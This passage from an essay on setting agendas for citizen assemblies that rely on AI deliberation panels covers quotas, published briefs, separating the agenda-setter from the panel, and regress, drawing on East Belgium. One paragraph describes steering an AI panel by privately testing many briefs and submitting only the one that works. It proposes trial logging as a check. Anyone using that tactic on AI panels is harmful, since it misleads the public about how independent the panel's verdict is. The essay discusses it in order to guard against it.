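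Signature thresholds don't solve this well. A high threshold shuts out small groups, as East Belgium found, and AI systems can help an organised campaign meet a low one. Quotas are harder to flood. Suppose 200 delegations may each submit one question and the assembly draws 20 by lot. A question submitted by one delegation has a 10% chance of being drawn, and one submitted by five has a chance of about 41%. Nobody can steer the draw, but it could easily leave out "whether". The assembly could instead fill half the places by lot and give the other half to the questions that the most delegations support. An unpopular question would then have some chance, and a widely shared one would be nearly certain to get in.

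A right to add options to a question creates less work for the panel than a right to add questions, because the panel can reuse much of its earlier work to compare a new option. If the assembly has the capacity for only one of these rights, it should probably start with options. But no new option will help much if the question itself is the problem, as it was for the small states.

### A published brief, open to comment

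The secretariat could also publish a draft brief and invite comments before the panel starts. Outsiders could then object to wording, premises and evidence, as well as to missing questions. For example, an astronomer could object that people would learn a great deal from waiting fifty years. If the secretariat kept the premise anyway, it would have to explain why in the record.

The duty to reply should cover only significant comments, or a few million machine-written letters could stop the process. Somebody then has to decide which comments are significant, and *Ohio v. EPA* shows that even judges disagree about this. The comments could also be as one-sided as the brief if only well-funded groups have time to write them.

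Publication also makes counterfactual prompts harder to disguise. The assembly could avoid this problem by publishing the questions, premises and list of evidence for comment, but withholding the exact final wording until the inspectors finish their tests.

### Separating the agenda-setter from the panel

East Belgium has one body choose the topic and another deliberate on it. The star-settlement secretariat and panel were also separate, but this prevented none of the problems with the brief. Separation is useful mainly if it keeps the agenda-setter from knowing how the panel will answer. The central bank's chair could choose his two propositions only because he knew what each member thought.

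This matters more with AI panels because they are easy to try out. Suppose each of twenty respectable-looking briefs has an independent 10% chance of producing the date the secretariat wants. If the secretariat tries all twenty in private, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. It can then submit a brief that worked, and the official record will show what looks like a single honest run. The assembly should therefore either deny the secretariat private access to the panel or require it to log every trial. Logging works only if the company running the models reports the trials itself, and even then the secretariat could practise on a similar model elsewhere.

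A drawback of strict separation is that a panel must answer the question as written, even though its members may discover that it is too narrow only after they have studied it. As a compromise, the commissioning body could set a broad remit and let the deliberators narrow it after hearing some initial evidence, or it could let the panel send a question back once, with reasons. The second option takes much less work than an open agenda, and it would have given a good panel a chance to ask why "never" was not an option.

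### Who sets the agenda for setting agendas?

All these rules face the same objection. Somebody has to decide who may submit questions, what counts as a significant comment and how many places go to the lottery. If the assembly appoints a committee to decide these things, somebody has to write the committee's brief, and so on without end.

This problem has arisen in practice in East Belgium. Niessen and Reuchamps, who were among the experts who designed the system there, point out that politicians and experts created a model of citizen participation without involving citizens. There were no former members to draw the first council from, so party groups appointed six members, six came from an earlier citizens' panel, and the other twelve were chosen by lot.

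The regress shows that no procedure is completely neutral, but some procedures are harder to abuse than others. Someone who writes the brief for a decision about the stars can tailor it to the answer they want. It is much harder to do this when writing general rules for the next thirty years of briefs, because the writer doesn't know what the questions will be or which side they will be on. Each step up the regress usually makes it harder to steer people toward a particular conclusion, as long as the rules are fixed before anyone knows what is at stake.

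Logs and published briefs also need fewer layers of oversight than the objection suggests, because a reader who thinks a rejection was unreasonable can say so without a higher committee's permission. The right to add items is more vulnerable to the objection, since whoever sets the quotas decides who has the right. Separation is the most vulnerable of the four, because it moves the power to set the agenda to another body without reducing it.

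Institutions can also check one another so that none has permanent final authority. A court can overrule an agency, a legislature can change the law that the court applies, and voters can replace the legislature. This lets people correct a bad rule when they notice it, but it also lets them weaken a good one. The parliament of East Belgium, which has the power to amend the system, dropped a signature threshold that had kept the public's ideas out and also reserved a place for its own ideas.

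General rules can be biased even if nobody can aim them at one decision. If only governments may submit questions, for example, the people who would be born on the settlers' ships have no one to ask questions for them about departure dates, who may authorise a voyage or what the settlers' laws should be. The governments that wrote the rules would see nothing unfair in them.
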